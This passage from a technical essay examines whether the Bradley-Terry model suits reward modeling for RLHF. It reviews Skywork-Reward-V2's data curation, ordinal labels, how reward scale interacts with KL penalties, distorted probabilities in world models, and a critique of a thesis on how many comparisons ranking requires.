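Labels might also be more useful if raters compared answers to different prompts. In the runs, reward models improved substantially when the simulated rater did this, especially when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Two random answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, and labels on close pairs are the least reliable. Comparisons across prompts would also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, which comparisons within a prompt do not. But judging whether a poem is better than an answer about tax is harder for a person than for a reward model.

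### Better data with the same loss

Skywork AI tried to improve the data instead of the formula. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes eight reward models that the company trained using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The team gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, using search engines and AI models where needed. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Finally, reward models helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

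The best model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the newer model scored 77.3 and the earlier one scored 64.2.

The team's other tests suggest that careful labeling made much of the difference. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. In one round of labeling, the starting model averaged 71.0. Adding pairs that people judged from only the conversation and the two answers raised the average to 71.4, and adding pairs they judged with guidelines and outside tools raised it to 74.2. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1.

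Changing the loss helped less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also examined reward models that others had built from Gemma-2-27B, and those with modified losses all averaged below Skywork's own earlier version. The paper warns that this may not hold for other model families, but the finding fits the results for general preference models, which gained less than two points over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2.

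This is the best practical argument for the Bradley-Terry model, but the filtering may have helped the model fit. For about 5 million pairs, the team kept a label only if it agreed with both a reward model trained on human-checked data and either a second reward model or a language model. Suppose 70% of raters want blunt career advice and 30% want sympathy. A filter like this would tend to discard the minority's labels, leaving data that a single score fits much better. The team also trained an experimental model on data that included many of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and the average benchmark score rose to 88.6. Many of the original labels were presumably mistakes. But the benchmarks count one answer in each pair as correct, so the higher score doesn't show how often reversing a label corrected a mistake and how often it overruled a minority.

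### Ties and graded labels

Some developers keep a single score but collect more detailed labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, replace the choice between "better" and "worse" with a number $Z$ from 0 to 1 and minimize

$$-Z\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

When $Z$ is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary loss. A tie has $Z=0.5$, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, and pulls the two scores together. If "slightly better" has $Z=0.75$, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

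Liu and colleagues consider the threshold in Rao and Kupper's model of ties unnecessary for reward models. A chat developer needs only the reward model's scores, whereas a football forecaster needs the probability of a draw. The threshold is also another setting to tune, and finer scales of preference would require more thresholds.

They tested different scales on simulated labels. A large reward model supplied the share of raters who would prefer each answer, and the team converted these shares into labels. They then trained two small reward models and tested them on RewardBench:

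| Labels used in training | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties brought most of the improvement. But on held-out pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. In a second experiment, the team fixed the number of examples and varied the share of ties from 0% to 75%, and accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend.

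The method works only if the labels are right on average, so if 80% of people prefer an answer, the average of $Z$ has to be 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. This asks raters to guess what others think, but most would probably use the label to say how much they care. If the labels are right on average, detailed labels also have the same expected loss as simple ones, so they help a reward model learn faster but don't change what it learns. With unlimited data, it would still rank answers by Borda count.

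Developers often collect graded labels and then discard the grades. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's raters for Llama 3 used four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then trained only on comparisons rated at the top two levels, and treated those levels alike.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of equal width. A 32-billion-parameter version of the rating model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, while a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 68.6. The second figure comes from DeepSeek's experiments, so the difference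 in formula may not explain the difference in scores. On the benchmark of real human preferences, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher, 68.3 to 63.9.

### When the size of the gap matters

Sun and colleagues claim only that ranking responses in the right order is enough for methods such as picking the best of several samples. RLHF with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. At $\beta=1$, the reward multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring response over the other by 2.7 when the gap is 1 and by 7.4 when it is 2. At $\beta=0.1$, those factors are 22,000 and nearly 500 million.

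If a reward model doubles every gap between scores, the developer can undo the error by doubling $\beta$. An error that stretches some gaps more than others is harder to fix. With true scores of 0, 1 and 2, equal starting probabilities and $\beta=1$, the best policy writes the third answer 67% of the time, but with learned scores of 0, 1 and 4, it writes that answer 94% of the time. Changing $\beta$ can't recover the right policy, because the two true gaps are equal and one of the learned gaps is three times the other. The same problem arises between prompts if the learned gaps are too wide for arithmetic and too narrow for poems.

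Developers can change the training method so that only the order of the scores matters. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces an answer's score with its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned scores 0, 1 and 4 then give the same ranks as the true scores, as would any other scores in the right order. But ranks discard useful information about how much better one answer is than another. If all of a model's replies to "Hello" are about equally good, ranking still spreads them evenly from 0 to 1, so training may favor some replies over others because of differences that nobody cares about.

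Even a perfect Bradley-Terry fit may have the wrong scale for training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that an extra point usually matters less for an answer that is already good. It proposes training on $\log\sigma(r-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is a reference score for the prompt. Raising an answer's score from 2 points below the reference to the reference adds 1.43 to this reward, while raising it from 2 points above to 4 points above adds only 0.11. An error in the log-odds therefore does not by itself show that a Bradley-Terry fit gives the wrong reward.

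The spread of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that RLHF is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's answers, no matter how accurately it ranks them. A more accurate reward model can therefore be less effective for training, and a reward model that works well for one language model can work poorly for another. Most benchmarks don't detect this effect because they measure only accuracy.

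### Outcomes that never happen

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) found that Bradley-Terry training mostly preserved the order of a language model's probability estimates but distorted their scale. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, they trained a small language model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube past another object. For each push, the model gave probabilities to 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching the target or falling off the table. The team knew the true frequencies because they had simulated every push 80 times with different friction, delays and positions. Before Bradley-Terry training, the model's estimate of the chance of an accident was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on layouts it had not seen.

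Shi and colleagues then continued training with comparisons. A simulated judge saw the outcome of one run and picked whichever of two proposed outcomes was closer to it. The training used the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model's log-probabilities as scores. They calculated in advance that the best fit to this loss would put an average of 37.9 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred in the 80 simulations. The trained models put 33 to 43 points there.

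A simpler example shows how this happens. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. The judge picks whichever answer is closer to where the cube ended up, so "middle" loses to "left" when the cube is on the left and beats it when the cube is on the right. Each of the three answers therefore wins half its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit gives them all the same score, so the model assigns a one-third chance to "middle", which never happens. More comparisons would not fix this. When the team instead used a loss based on the judge's actual rule, the model learned from the same comparisons without this error.

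The model's most likely outcome still matched the true one in about 94% of conditions, almost as often as before. How much decisions suffered depended on how the team used the probabilities. With the old cutoff for acceptable risk, the model rejected too many safe pushes. A new cutoff fixed this because the model still ranked conditions by risk about as well as before. However, the model became worse at choosing between different pushes, a decision that doesn't use a cutoff.

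The labels came from simulated events, so only some of this applies to human raters. A chat model isn't supposed to write each answer as often as it occurs in the world, so giving probability to an answer that nobody would have written is not an error in itself. The training also had no KL penalty, but its loss matches that of DPO with a constant reference model and $\beta=1$, so developers shouldn't read the probabilities of a model trained this way as forecasts. A loss based on the judge's rule can't be used for most human labels, because nobody knows the raters' rule.

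The effect of uneven sampling does carry over, because it depends only on which pairs the judge sees and how often each side wins. Shi and colleagues drew most of the proposed outcomes from the model's own predictions, so likely outcomes came up more often. As a result, the best Bradley-Terry fit no longer ranked outcomes by Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

RLHF comparisons can be uneven in the same way, because raters mostly see what the policy tends to write. In the front-door example, blue overtakes red if raters compare blue with red more than twice as often as they compare either one with green, even though no rater has changed their mind. A policy that gradually stops suggesting green could cause this.

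### Whether misfit makes ranking expensive

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes a much stronger claim against the Bradley-Terry model, about how many comparisons a developer needs to recover the full ranking of $n$ answers. If the model holds and neighboring scores differ by at least $\Delta$, the number grows as $n\log n/\Delta^2$. Guo states that if the true percentages differ from the model's by up to $\gamma$, the number jumps to at least the order of $n^2/\gamma^2$, however small $\gamma$ is.

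The setting is pessimistic because raters compare random pairs and an adversary chooses the deviations that best hide the ranking. Guo also infers the size of $\gamma$ in real data from how often annotators disagree, but annotators can disagree without deviating from the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a 73% to 27% split between two answers fits the model perfectly.

The proof doesn't support the claim either. It shows that at least $\log n/(4\gamma^2)$ comparisons are necessary, then replaces that bound with $n^2/\gamma^2$ without deriving the new one. For 500 answers and a $\gamma$ of 0.1, the first bound is about 155 and the second is 25 million. The main text applies the result to any misfit, but the appendix applies it only when $\gamma$ exceeds $\Delta/n$. The formula also gives a smaller number as the misfit grows, so it makes little sense as a measure of the harm misfit does. A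 large enough misfit can reverse the order of two close answers, and extra comparisons can't correct that, just as they can't correct a bias that raters share.

Older results suggest that ranking without the Bradley-Terry model need not take many more comparisons. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that counting each item's wins is an optimal way to rank, with no assumptions about how often one item beats another. By a standard calculation, about $n\log n/\delta^2$ comparisons are enough to rank $n$ items if neighboring items' win rates differ by at least $\delta$. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, 2016) shows that when an algorithm can choose which pair to compare next and no outcome is nearly certain, the Bradley-Terry assumption reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic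 factor. But these methods rank items by wins, so they are useful only to a developer who accepts that ranking as the goal.

In Guo's simulations with 100 items, the number of comparisons needed rose from 1,847 to 15,329 when $\gamma$ went from 0 to 0.01. That is a large increase, but it is far below $n^2/\gamma^2$, which would be 100 million.

### Policies trained on the wrong formula

To find out whether the Bradley-Terry model is good enough, researchers need to make its assumptions false by a known amount and measure the policy that comes out of training. Few have done this. Guo simulated it with 500 items and networks of different sizes:

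| Largest error in the predicted percentages | DPO, large network | RLHF, small network | RLHF, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 10 points | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| 20 points | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.841 |

The figures are the policy's average reward, which misfit lowered in every case, but by less when the reward model was large. Guo's explanation is that a large reward model can absorb most of the error. This assumes that such a network can represent a nearly correct reward, but even if it can, training with the Bradley-Terry loss may not find that reward.

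*Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports a cleaner test in two simulated control environments. The simulated raters' chance of choosing the better behavior rose in a straight line with the reward gap, while most of the training methods assumed the logistic curve. Most of these methods performed significantly worse, including an online version of DPO and PPO with a learned reward model. The raters met Sun and colleagues' conditions, since they all shared one reward and usually preferred the better behavior, but the wrong curve still hurt performance, at least with the amount of data and training in this test. The paper's own method, which estimates only which of two behaviors is preferred, performed about as well as before. Relying on order therefore seems safest when the training method uses only order.

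If the logistic curve has the wrong shape, developers can try to learn the right one from data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) keeps one score per item but fits a rising curve to the data instead. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that the wrong curve can misalign a policy, and develops ways to train policies on preferences without knowing the right one. Both approaches still assume a single score, so they don't help when raters want different things.

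Language models have had less of this kind of testing. Shirali and colleagues' test with three simulated groups measured how accurately the trained models ranked answers, not the quality of the answers the policies wrote. In October 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* still called the effect of a false Bradley-Terry assumption on DPO a "less studied question".
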